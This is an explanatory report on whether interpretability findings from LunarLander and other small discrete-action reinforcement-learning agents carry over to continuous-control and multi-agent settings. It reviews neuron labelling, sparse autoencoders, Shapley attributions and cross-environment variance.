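# Do interpretability findings from one discrete-action environment hold in continuous control and multi-agent settings?

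## Background: learning agents, the LunarLander task and interpretability claims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a physics simulation or a factory floor, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Most agents today are neural networks, and nobody can tell by looking at a network's weights why it selects one action over another. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the numbers the network computes between receiving an observation and selecting an action.

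Much of this work uses small, simple tasks that agents learn quickly. One is LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (2026), a study of how trained agents behave, describes it as a widely used benchmark. The lander chooses from four actions and is the only agent in its environment. Robot arms, however, need motor commands that can take any value within a range, and cars share the road with other drivers. Whether findings about the inside of a lander's network also hold for those agents depends on the kind of finding and on some details of the lander task that are easy to misdescribe.

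### How an agent learns to act

At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s$, and chooses an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$, which is a single number, and a new state $s'$. The standard formal model of this process is the Markov decision process (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that assigns a probability to each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future.

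An agent that grabbed the largest immediate reward at every step would do badly at most tasks. Training therefore aims at the return, a sum of future rewards in which distant ones count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. For a lander with $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-point bonus 200 steps away adds only about 13 points to the current return.

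The policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. A lander that drops fast just above the ground may have lost few points so far, but its value is already low because it is about to crash. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state.

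Neural networks compute these quantities in the agents this report covers. The network that chooses actions is called the actor. With four actions, it typically outputs four scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. The network that predicts return is called the critic, and it may share layers with the actor or be separate.

Three training algorithms recur. DQN (deep Q-network) has no separate actor. One network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action, training moves each estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This works well when there are few enough actions to compare them all. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an actor and a critic together. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and it keeps training stable by removing the incentive to move an action's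 probability far from its old value in one round of updates. SAC (soft actor-critic) also has an actor and critics, learns from stored past experience, and rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied as well as for collecting return. Researchers use it mostly where actions are continuous. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) follows a common pattern, using PPO for LunarLander and SAC for four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker. Comparing the lander's network with the walker's in such a set-up would change the algorithm as well as the form of the action.

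### The LunarLander task

The environment belongs to Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning tasks. According to its documentation page, *Lunar Lander*, each episode begins with the craft at the top centre of the screen and a random push. At every step the agent receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position relative to the pad ($x$, $y$), horizontal and vertical velocity ($v_x$, $v_y$), the angle of the craft ($\theta$), its angular velocity, and two indicators ($c_L$, $c_R$) that equal 1 when the left or right leg touches the ground. It then takes one of four actions: fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. Because the agent can take only one action per step, it has to alternate between engines when the craft needs to brake and straighten up at once. An episode ends when the craft crashes, drifts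 off the side of the screen or comes to rest, and Gymnasium caps it at 1,000 steps.

All eight numbers in a LunarLander observation have names a person understands, which is much of the task's appeal for interpretability. *ReShap* (2026), for example, writes the decision rules of lander agents as weighted sums of these numbers.

The documentation lists the reward terms in words, and the list invites a misreading. It has 10 points for each leg on the ground, which sounds like 10 points per step. In Oleg Klimov's source file, *lunar_lander.py* (an older version of the task), the reward is a change in a running score:

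$$\Phi = -100\sqrt{x^2+y^2} \;-\; 100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2} \;-\; 100\,|\theta| \;+\; 10\,c_L + 10\,c_R$$

$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - 0.3\,m_t - 0.03\,k_t$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the main engine fires and $k_t$ is 1 if a side engine does. The agent gains 10 points when a leg touches down and loses them if the leg lifts off. On the final step, this formula is replaced by a fixed reward of $-100$ if the lander crashes or leaves the screen, or $+100$ if it comes to rest.

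Because the reward is a difference, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel when summed over an episode. Apart from fuel and the final bonus or penalty, the undiscounted score depends only on where the craft started and where it ended. The constants in the file put the starting height at $y \approx 1.41$, so the descent to the pad adds about 141 points. Contact by both legs adds 20 and coming to rest adds 100, while fuel use subtracts about 30, by the file's estimate for a hand-written controller. The total is roughly 230, plus any points the craft gains by losing its initial speed. Gymnasium counts an episode as solved at 200.

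A high score alone is weak evidence that the network represents the landing pad as such. The lander gets the bonus for coming to rest wherever it stops, so one that settles a little outside the flags loses some points for distance but can still pass 200. The reward formula also has no term for angular velocity, so if an agent develops a feature for spin, it does so because spin leads to tilt, which reduces the reward, or because spin makes a crash more likely.

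Gymnasium's documentation also lists known bugs in the simulator. The side thrusters shift position on the body as the craft rotates, so the torque they produce depends on the angle. The units are also inconsistent. The fifth number in the observation is the angle in radians, but the sixth must be multiplied by 2.5 to give the angular velocity in radians per second. A network trained on this task learns the simulator's physics, including its bugs, so some of what a researcher finds inside the network may be specific to this simulator and not apply to landing in general.

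LunarLander's actions are discrete, although six of its eight inputs vary continuously, and this matters for comparisons with robots. Papers differ in whether they label the task by its inputs or its actions. *DiPRL* (2026), on policies in the form of readable programs, classes LunarLander as a discrete-action task, separate from tasks like one in which a simulated cheetah receives a motor command of six real numbers. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) refers to a "continuous Lunar Lander environment" but lists the usual four discrete actions. Santana lists the same four and says that the problem involves challenges of continuous control. Both descriptions are defensible because the craft moves through continuous space, but neither paper is evidence about continuous control in the usual sense, where the actions themselves are real numbers.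 Gymnasium also offers a version with continuous throttles, which adds to the confusion. The standard version has none, and the documentation justifies this with control theory, which says the best strategy is to run an engine at full power or switch it off.

### Reading and changing a network

When a lander agent processes its eight inputs, each hidden layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A small policy network might have 128 activations per layer, which can be written as a vector $h$, or a point in 128-dimensional space. Most interpretability work is based on the hope that some directions in that space represent things a person could name.

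*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "feature" to mean a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any neuron or direction claimed to represent something. The looser sense is more useful for comparing studies because it leaves the causal effect to be tested.

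A probe is a simple model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations $h$. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, with $W$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. To build one for the lander, a researcher could record activations over a few hundred flights, label each with the craft's vertical velocity, and check the predictions on new flights. Success would mean little here, because vertical velocity is one of the eight inputs and even a network with random weights is likely to pass much of it along. For this sort of reason, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random representations. They also recommend comparing it with one trained on random labels, which shows how much the probe can memorise. A more informative target would be something the agent has to compute, such as whether the present course ends in a crash.

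Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations and proposes features of its own. It is a second network, with an encoder $E$ that turns $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z = E(h)$ and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \,\right]$$

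The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The network could lower the penalty without zeroing any activations by making them all tiny and the decoder's weights huge, so researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction. With an eightfold expansion, a layer of 128 neurons yields a dictionary of 1,024 candidate features, of which a handful should be active at any moment. One feature might be active only while one leg touches the ground and the other is in the air. The SAE doesn't provide this description, so a person or another model looks at the moments when the feature is most active and writes a label.

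To learn whether a feature matters to the agent, one has to interfere with it. Ablation removes it. For a feature direction $w$, a common method subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Suppose $w$ is a direction for tilt. If the lander stops correcting its angle after the subtraction, tilt information along that direction contributed to the corrections. If the lander carries on as before, the network may still have used the information. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy or another pathway may have compensated for the loss. The lander can also infer a good deal about its tilt from angular velocity and recent motion. Their survey proposes a necessity score, equal to one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. A score of 1 should mean that all of the performance has gone,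 but LunarLander scores can fall below zero, so an agent that drops from 250 to $-150$ would get a necessity of 1.6.

Steering instead adds to a feature. The researcher takes a direction $v$, often the average activation in one kind of situation minus the average in another, and computes $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, one could subtract the average activation during slow descents from the average during fast descents, add the resulting "falling fast" direction during a gentle approach, and count how often the main engine fires. More firing would be evidence that the direction influences braking, but it would not show how the network brakes, because adding one direction can change several features at once. A direction that works on one task or model may also fail on another.

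### Four claims that a study may make

If a researcher reports a vertical-speed feature in a lander agent, the claim might be only that a probe can recover vertical speed from the activations. Barez and colleagues maintain that probing alone supports no stronger claim, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use.

A claim of meaning is more specific, namely that a particular neuron or direction represents vertical speed rather than something correlated with it. This is hard to establish because a competent lander slows down as it descends. Speed and height are therefore correlated in its recorded flights, and the label "fast" may fit a neuron's activity no better than "high up". Flights without this correlation, such as a fast drop near the surface, would show which label fits better, but the researcher has to set them up because a trained agent rarely produces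 them unprompted.

Another claim is that the feature is used, meaning that the agent's behaviour depends on it. A sensible label doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from ablation, steering or a similar intervention.

The last property is role, meaning what the feature does at a given place in the network. In the actor's final hidden layer, a direction for vertical speed might raise the score of the main engine. In the critic, a direction that also represents vertical speed might lower the predicted return. Only the actor chooses actions, so if the two networks are separate, removing the critic's direction after training would not change how the agent flies. A claim about role therefore has to name the network, the layer and the output that the feature affects.

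Some of these claims can hold in a new task while others fail. Vertical speed may be readable in every flying agent tested, simply because every agent receives it as an input, while only some agents act on it. A unit can keep its role while its meaning changes. For example, a unit that triggers braking might respond to the ground in one task and to another vehicle in the next. A new network can also still use a quantity that a linear probe misses, if it stores that quantity in a curved form. A study that shows a probe working in a second environment therefore shows that readability carried over, but not that the other three claims did.

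The question about transfer is therefore four questions: whether a feature's readability, meaning, use and role in an agent that chooses from a short list of actions in one task also hold in an agent that outputs continuous motor commands, or in one whose results depend on what other agents do. Researchers who work on discrete tasks sometimes raise the question of continuous control themselves. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a regularity in networks that play four video games, all with discrete actions, and leaves open whether it would appear in simulated locomotion or robotic manipulation, where the geometry of the action space is fundamentally different.

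## What has been found inside LunarLander and other small discrete-action agents

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) take the closest look at single neurons in a LunarLander agent, in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one DQN on LunarLander and another on Blackjack, each with three layers of 64 units. For each neuron, they looked for a short logical statement about the state that is true when the neuron is active. For example, one LunarLander neuron is active when either leg touches the ground. Other researchers have extracted features from agents that play Ms. Pacman or sort objects by a hidden rule. Some have measured how a LunarLander agent behaves, or how evenly it uses its neurons, without identifying what any part of the network represents. Most of the evidence is correlational, and the few interventions differ considerably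 in what they can show.

### Labels for single neurons

Jiang and colleagues start from yes-or-no questions about the state, which they call atomic concepts. For the lander they cut horizontal position into six bands and height into seven, treat velocity, angle and spin in the same way, and add the two leg contacts. A search procedure joins these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" into statements of up to five concepts. A neuron counts as active when its value is above zero. The researchers run 10,000 sampled states through the network and score each statement by its Jaccard similarity to the neuron's activity:

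$$J(A, C) = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of states in which the neuron is active and $C$ is the set in which the statement is true. Suppose a neuron is active in 1,000 states, a leg is on the ground in 1,100, and both are true in 900. The union has 1,200 states, so the score is 900/1,200, or 0.75. The search can't try every combination, so it keeps the ten best statements at each length and builds on those. The best statement it finds becomes the neuron's label.

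Some labels are simple. Neuron 19 has the label "left leg or right leg on the ground", and neuron 41 has "nearly upright, and left leg not on the ground". Neuron 5, which has a strong connection to the left engine, has a longer one:

$$\big(\lnot X_{[-0.25,\,0]} \land \lnot \theta_{[-1,\,-0.15]} \land (V_{x\,[-0.4,\,0.2]} \lor X_{[0.25,\,0.4]})\big) \lor \theta_{[0.15,\,1]}$$

The subscripts give the bands, and the symbols $\lnot$, $\land$ and $\lor$ mean "not", "and" and "or". The label is true if the craft tilts by more than 0.15 radians in the positive direction. It is also true if all three of these conditions hold: the craft is not slightly left of the pad's centre, it does not tilt past $-0.15$, and either its horizontal velocity or its position falls in the band given in the inner bracket.

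Jiang and colleagues tested this label on a state with $x = 0.27$, $v_x = -0.13$ and $\theta = 0.13$. The craft is to the right of the pad and its tilt is well above $-0.15$, so the first two conditions hold. Its horizontal velocity is between $-0.4$ and $0.2$, which satisfies the inner bracket. The label is therefore true, and the neuron's value was positive as expected, at 4.00. The network fired the left engine. When the researchers moved the craft to $x = -0.24$ and left the other inputs alone, the first condition failed. The tilt of 0.13 was also just below the 0.15 that would have made the label true by the other route, so the label was false. The neuron's value fell to $-4.48$, and the network fired the main engine instead.

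This is decent evidence about when neuron 5 is active. Jiang and colleagues also take it as evidence that the label captures the network's decision-making, but it is much weaker evidence for that. Moving the craft half a unit sideways changes the input to the whole network, not only to neuron 5, and a competent lander ought to act differently on the other side of the pad whatever neuron 5 does. One could test the neuron itself by leaving the craft at 0.27, setting the neuron to zero and checking whether the left engine still fires.

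The label also predicts that the neuron should turn back on at $x = -0.30$, where the craft is outside the forbidden band again and every condition holds. This would be easy to check. It would be strange for a neuron to favour the left engine when the craft is right of the pad, turn off just left of it, and turn on again farther left. The band's left edge may be an artifact of the search, and "right of the pad" may describe the neuron better. If few sampled states lie that far left, the two labels would have nearly the same Jaccard score.

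The Blackjack tests share the first weakness. Neuron 28 is active when the player's cards total 17 to 21, with a Jaccard score of 0.92. When the researchers changed a total of 20 to 14, the neuron switched off and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. But any decent player hits on 14 against a dealer's 9, so the switch is weak evidence of the neuron's role. The neuron's output weights, 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for hitting, are more informative because they don't depend on the altered hand. At a total of 20, the neuron's value was 2.044. If it feeds the output directly, as the listed weights suggest, it adds about 0.76 to the value of sticking and 0.32 to the value of hitting. It therefore favors sticking by 0.44, in a game where a hand usually wins or loses one point.

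A high Jaccard score can also be misleading. Neuron 6 scores 0.89 for the label "the total is not 9, 10 or 11". Those totals make up 21 of the 169 equally likely opening pairs of cards, or about 12%, so a neuron active in every state would score about 0.88 on opening hands. Jiang and colleagues exclude neurons active in fewer than 5% of states but set no upper limit.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to a PPO agent on the continuous-throttle version of LunarLander and found "similar interpretable structures". They suggest that networks tend to break the landing task down in similar ways regardless of how the agent controls the craft. The result is encouraging, but they give no neurons, labels or scores for the continuous agent. Both versions also had the same observations, physics and list of concepts, so one would expect similar labels even if the two networks chose actions quite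 differently.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Labelling neurons one at a time makes sense only if single neurons are the right unit of analysis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which has made them less attractive as the basic unit. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions in activation space instead.

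DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained 24 deep Q networks (DQNs) to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each. The agents see the screen as pixels, with no input labelled "ghost" or "power-up", and choose among nine joystick positions. Each SAE expands the 512 activations of a late layer into 2,048 features. It keeps the 50 highest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, rather than penalising large activations.

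Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 2,500 games. In the earlier work on other networks that DuPlessie cites, the share was 10% to 50%, even counting features that are almost never active. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer features were alive than the layer has neurons, even though SAEs are designed to find more concepts than neurons. Dead features also mean the live ones must be active more often, because fifty features must be active on every frame. If 80% are dead, the remaining 410 or so are active on about 12% of frames on average, and DuPlessie regards features active on more than roughly 10% of frames as unlikely to be interpretable. Many of the live features are active less often than the average, though, and most of those that DuPlessie expected to be interpretable were.

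The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features. Average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411, and a quadratic curve fitted to the 24 data points explains about a third of the variation ($R^2 = 0.332$, $p = 0.015$). DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may be capturing something like the true number of features the game requires.

Activation outliers could also explain the number of live features in the Ms. Pacman agents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces dead features to a few network dimensions that have large values on every input, which bias the SAE so that most of its features are stuck at zero before training starts. If this happens in these agents, that number depends partly on the scale of a few activations, and less on how many concepts the game requires. Measuring the outliers in the 24 DQNs would help decide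 between the two explanations.

DuPlessie's work on individual features goes further than labelling, because it also calculates what they do to the agent's choices. DuPlessie's earlier report, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, explains why this is easy in the last hidden layer. Only a linear step separates that layer from the action values. If $d_j$ is the direction the SAE's decoder assigns to feature $j$, $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $W$ holds the output weights, then removing the feature changes the action values by exactly

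$$\Delta Q = -z_j \, W d_j$$

In the earlier report, feature 55 is active on about 1% of frames, when Ms. Pacman travels left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the values of continuing left and turning up, and lowers the value of turning back. In the later study, feature 748 is most active when she leaves the bottom-right corner with a power-up, and removing it makes moving down or right more attractive. In both cases the effect fits the situation. But DuPlessie measured the effect on action values, which other features may outweigh, so the results don't show whether the agent plays worse without feature 748.

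Feature 63 is active both when the agent is heading for a power-up in the top-right corner and when there is a ghost to eat nearby. This is puzzling because the usual cause is an SAE with too few features, and this one had well over a thousand to spare.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that has to infer a rule missing from its inputs. In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), the agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. One of two rules applies in each episode. For example, triangles go in bucket 3 under the first rule and bucket 2 under the second. No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so a single move is enough to tell which one applies. The agent is a six-layer transformer that processes its history of moves and feedback as a sequence. It learned to try one rule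 and switch to the other after a rejection.

The SAE in this study adds a third term to the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty:

$$\alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the agent's action logits (its scores before the softmax), and $G$ is a linear map that predicts them from the feature activations $z$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the prediction term encourages the SAE to keep information that matters for the agent's choice, even if it contributes little to the reconstruction. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain behaviour, but it makes finding features for actions less surprising. Comparing this SAE with one trained at $\alpha = 0$ would show how many of those features the term produced. Continuous motor commands need a different version of the term because they do not come as a list of logits.

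To test whether the SAE's features match concepts such as "the agent picks bucket 2", Tan and colleagues first select every feature for which the agent picks bucket 2 at least 80% of the time when the feature is active. They then measure the share of bucket-2 decisions in which at least one of these features is active. This share is 100% for the four buckets and 78.5% for the four shapes. These figures somewhat overstate how well the features match the concepts. When any of the selected features for a bucket is active, the agent picks that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features are wrong in different decisions and the errors add up. The dictionary is also large (one of the features is number 8720), and a feature that is active in only a handful of decisions can reach 80% by luck.

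The examples are more persuasive than the totals. One feature is active at the start of episodes, when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing a rule it can't yet know is right. In another episode, the agent puts a triangle in bucket 2 and the game rejects it. The features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" are active on that move, and those for "triangle" and "bucket 3" are active on the next. The active features therefore change along with the agent's action. Tan and colleagues did not remove or amplify features, so it is unknown whether any of them causes the change.

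### Neuron activity during training

Some measurements of a network's interior assign no meaning to anything in it. Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026), in *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, asked whether the pattern of active neurons early in training predicts how well a PPO agent will end up. Their measure, the Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator (OUI), uses a fixed batch of $B$ states. If neuron $j$ is active on $s_j$ of them, a layer of $d$ neurons has

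$$\text{OUI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\min(s_j,\; B - s_j)}{\lfloor B/2 \rfloor}$$

A neuron active on 512 of 1,024 states contributes the maximum of 1. One active on 1,000 of them contributes less than 0.05, because it hardly distinguishes one state from another.

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues trained agents on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander and MiniGrid (a small grid world seen as images). On each task they tested 13 learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the network's weights, with 10 seeds for each rate. The total of 390 runs is large for this field. The actor and critic were separate networks, so they could be compared. In the best runs, the actor's OUI was high and the critic's was intermediate. At high learning rates, many of the critic's neurons became always active or always inactive, typically before performance had fully collapsed.

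OUI also helped identify promising runs a tenth of the way through training. A run counted as successful if its final return was in the top 20% for its task. A rule that combined early return with OUI kept 11 runs, of which 9 were successful (81.8%). Early return alone, at a similar setting, kept 26 runs, of which 11 were successful (42.3%). Both rules missed more than 85% of the successful runs, so they are useful for finding a few good runs early, but not most of them.

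These results don't show what a neuron represents or whether the agent uses it. The learning rate affects both OUI and the return, so OUI could reflect good training without contributing to it. The difference between actor and critic is relevant to transfer because it appeared in all three tasks despite their different inputs. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues note that continuous control is untested.

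### Inputs and behaviour

Researchers can also leave the interior alone and ask which inputs a policy depends on. *ReShap* does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Here the team is the lander's eight inputs. If $v(C)$ is the policy's average output when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known, input $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

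With $n = 8$, the sum covers 128 sets, and each term is the change in output when input $i$ becomes known. The study compares agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic, which resembles PPO but does not limit how far each update can move the policy). Vertical velocity ranked first for all three agents. Height ranked second for the DQN and PPO agents, while horizontal position ranked second for the A2C agent.

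Vertical velocity ranks first under three algorithms, which is some reason to expect the same of other landers. The second place is harder to interpret because the method fills in unknown inputs from states the agent visits, where height and vertical velocity are correlated. An input that the policy ignores can therefore receive credit because it helps predict one that the policy uses. The ranking also depends on the method. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks horizontal position first in LunarLander and vertical velocity second. Its ranking comes from a causal model of the environment's dynamics, so it may reflect what matters to the landing more than what matters to a particular policy.

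*ReShap* also trains simple models to copy each agent. For LunarLander, one of these is a linear regression that predicts a number from the eight inputs. The researchers round that number to the nearest action: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. *ReShap* calls this "ill-posed". The numbers are only names, but the regression treats them as amounts, so it places the left engine midway between doing nothing and firing the main engine.

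The regression can miss an input that strongly affects which action the agent chooses. Suppose an agent fires the left and right engines equally often when it descends slowly, and fires the main engine when it falls fast. The average action number is 2 in both cases, so the regression would give vertical velocity no weight. This may have happened with the DQN agent, where vertical velocity has the highest Shapley value but a regression weight of only $-0.03$. A regression on throttle settings would not have this problem, because those are amounts.

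The regression copies crashed in flight. The copy of the PPO agent earned $-258\%$ of the original's return, and the copy of the DQN agent earned $-1{,}471\%$. Logistic regression, which scores each action separately, kept 99% of the PPO agent's return. A copy can also choose the same action as the agent in most states and still perform very differently. For the DQN agent, a decision tree matched the agent's action in 78% of states but earned less than half its return. Logistic regression matched it in 73% of states and earned almost twice its return, so the formula may be a good controller but is a poor description of the agent.

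*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* stays outside the network altogether and describes the motion that an agent produces. It fits a linear model to recorded flights:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t$$

Here $z_t$ contains delayed copies of the state, and $u_t$ marks which action the agent took. Without further actions, the size of a pattern of motion is multiplied at each step by the magnitude of its eigenvalue of $A$. After 100 steps, a pattern shrinks to about 37% of its original size if that magnitude is 0.99 and grows to 2.7 times its original size if it is 1.01. The study tracks the largest eigenvalue and a measure of controllability, which is roughly the number of independent directions of motion that the actions can influence in the fitted model.

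The study repeated this with 25 independently trained models on each of CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-part arm above a line. In LunarLander, PPO agents scored higher than A2C agents and were more stable and more controllable. In CartPole, the reward of the A2C agents barely moved for 1,000 rounds of training, but their stability and controllability, as measured from the fitted model, improved towards the end of that period. When training continued for another 1,000 rounds, the reward rose as well, with a large improvement by round 1,600.

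As agents improved, the largest eigenvalue fell in both LunarLander and Acrobot, but the study interprets the fall as greater stability in LunarLander and as less stable, more transient motion in Acrobot, where the arm has to be in full swing to clear the line. Both interpretations can be right, since a fall towards 1 from above stops motion from growing, while a fall further below 1 makes it die out faster. But anyone who had learned from LunarLander that a falling eigenvalue means a steadier agent would have misread Acrobot, even though all three tasks have discrete actions and a single agent.

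### Which findings rest on an intervention

The agents in these six studies have small networks and few actions to choose from. The landers whose size the researchers report have 64 or 128 neurons per layer, and the Ms. Pacman players have fewer than 880,000 weights. There are two actions in CartPole and nine in Ms. Pacman. Many of the agents, including every lander, receive quantities like speed and angle as separate inputs, so a neuron that tracks one of these may only be passing it on. The studies differ more in what the researchers changed and what they then measured than in the agents they used.

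| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What this can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One input, in selected states | A neuron's value and the chosen action | Meaning of a neuron |
| DuPlessie | One feature at a time | Action values | Role of a feature near the output |
| Tan and colleagues | Nothing in the trained agent | When features are active | Meaning of a feature |
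| Fernández-Hernández and colleagues | Learning rate and seed | Balance of neuron activity, return | Early signs of good training |
| *ReShap* | Which inputs are known | The policy's average output | Dependence on inputs |
| *Koopman with Control* | Training algorithm and length | States and actions | Changes in behaviour |

Only DuPlessie intervened on a feature inside a trained agent. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports a comparable experiment on a network that predicts an Atari game but does not play it. The researchers trained linear probes for the positions of the ball and the paddle, then shifted the network's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more (a correlation of 0.97), and shifts along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball directions. Shifts of the same size in random directions would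 be a good control, since any large enough shift is likely to change the output.

The same experiment would be easy to run on a lander. A researcher could shift or remove neuron 5 during flight and record which engines fire and whether the craft still lands. None of the six studies did this, so the evidence that a lander acts on a particular internal feature still comes from correlations, output weights and changes to its inputs.

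## What a result from one environment can support

Suppose a researcher runs the missing experiment by training 25 landers that differ only in seed, finding a vertical-speed feature in each network and removing it in flight. The necessity score, which is the share of performance lost, averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10 between landers. This would be better causal evidence than any of the lander studies offers, but it would not show how much such a feature matters to an agent in a different environment, however many landers the researcher trained.

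### Seeds and environments

A simple model shows why. Write the effect measured in environment $e$ with seed $s$ as

$$y_{es} = \mu + u_e + \varepsilon_{es}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect over all the environments the researcher cares about, $u_e$ is how far environment $e$ departs from that average, and $\varepsilon_{es}$ is the variation between seeds. Call the variance of the environment term $\tau^2$ and the variance of the seed term $\sigma^2$. The average over $n$ seeds in a single environment then varies around $\mu$ with variance

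$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. In the example, the standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{25} = 0.02$, so the 95% range for the true effect in LunarLander is about $0.60 \pm 0.04$. This range applies only to LunarLander. The true effect in a new environment has its own departure from the average, so the gap between it and the LunarLander result has variance $2\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. If $\tau$ were 0.20 and the departures followed a normal distribution, the 95% range for the new environment would be about $0.60 \pm 0.56$. Within that range, removing the feature could do almost nothing or reduce the agent's score by more than its full value, which can happen where scores go below zero. With 2,500 seeds instead of 25, the margin would fall only from 0.556 to 0.554.

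The figure of 0.20 is invented, and data from one environment cannot provide a real one. The data contain only the sum $\mu + u_e$, so they fit $\tau = 0$ as well as $\tau = 0.5$. Anyone who generalises from LunarLander is therefore relying on a value of $\tau$ from another source. Adding a second environment makes it possible to estimate $\tau$, but so poorly that the multiplier for a 95% range is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96.

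The value of $\tau$ also depends on which environments the researcher considers. It may be small for landing tasks that differ only in gravity, and large for a collection of landers, robot arms and cars. Trott (2025) raises the same problem for language models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott describes a trained model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of such models would be.

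Trott's own experiment tracked attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. It followed the heads that attend to the word just before, through training in nine seeds of each of four model sizes. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. All of these models trained on the same text, so the agreement is strong evidence about seeds and sizes but no evidence about training data, the nearest counterpart of a reinforcement-learning environment. The layer in which the heads appeared varied much more than the growth curves did, so a finding about where a feature sits may fail to replicate even in a second lander, let alone in a robot.

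There are some hints that $\tau$ is not small. Even with 25 models trained per task, the Koopman study found that a falling eigenvalue meant steadier motion in LunarLander but livelier motion in Acrobot. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracted symbolic rules that approximate a trained policy in a simulated warehouse, an $11 \times 10$ grid with 32 shelves, then checked how often the rules applied in harder and larger versions of the same warehouse. The rate generally fell for every action, most of all on a $20 \times 10$ grid with 80 shelves. A lower rate could mean that the agents behave differently or only that the situations the rules describe come up less often. Either way, a summary of behaviour on the small grid covers less of what happens on the large one.

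Many findings are closer to yes or no than to a number, such as whether a network has a feature for contact with the ground. If a finding holds in all $k$ environments that researchers tried, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with this at the 95% level solves $(1-p)^k = 0.05$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

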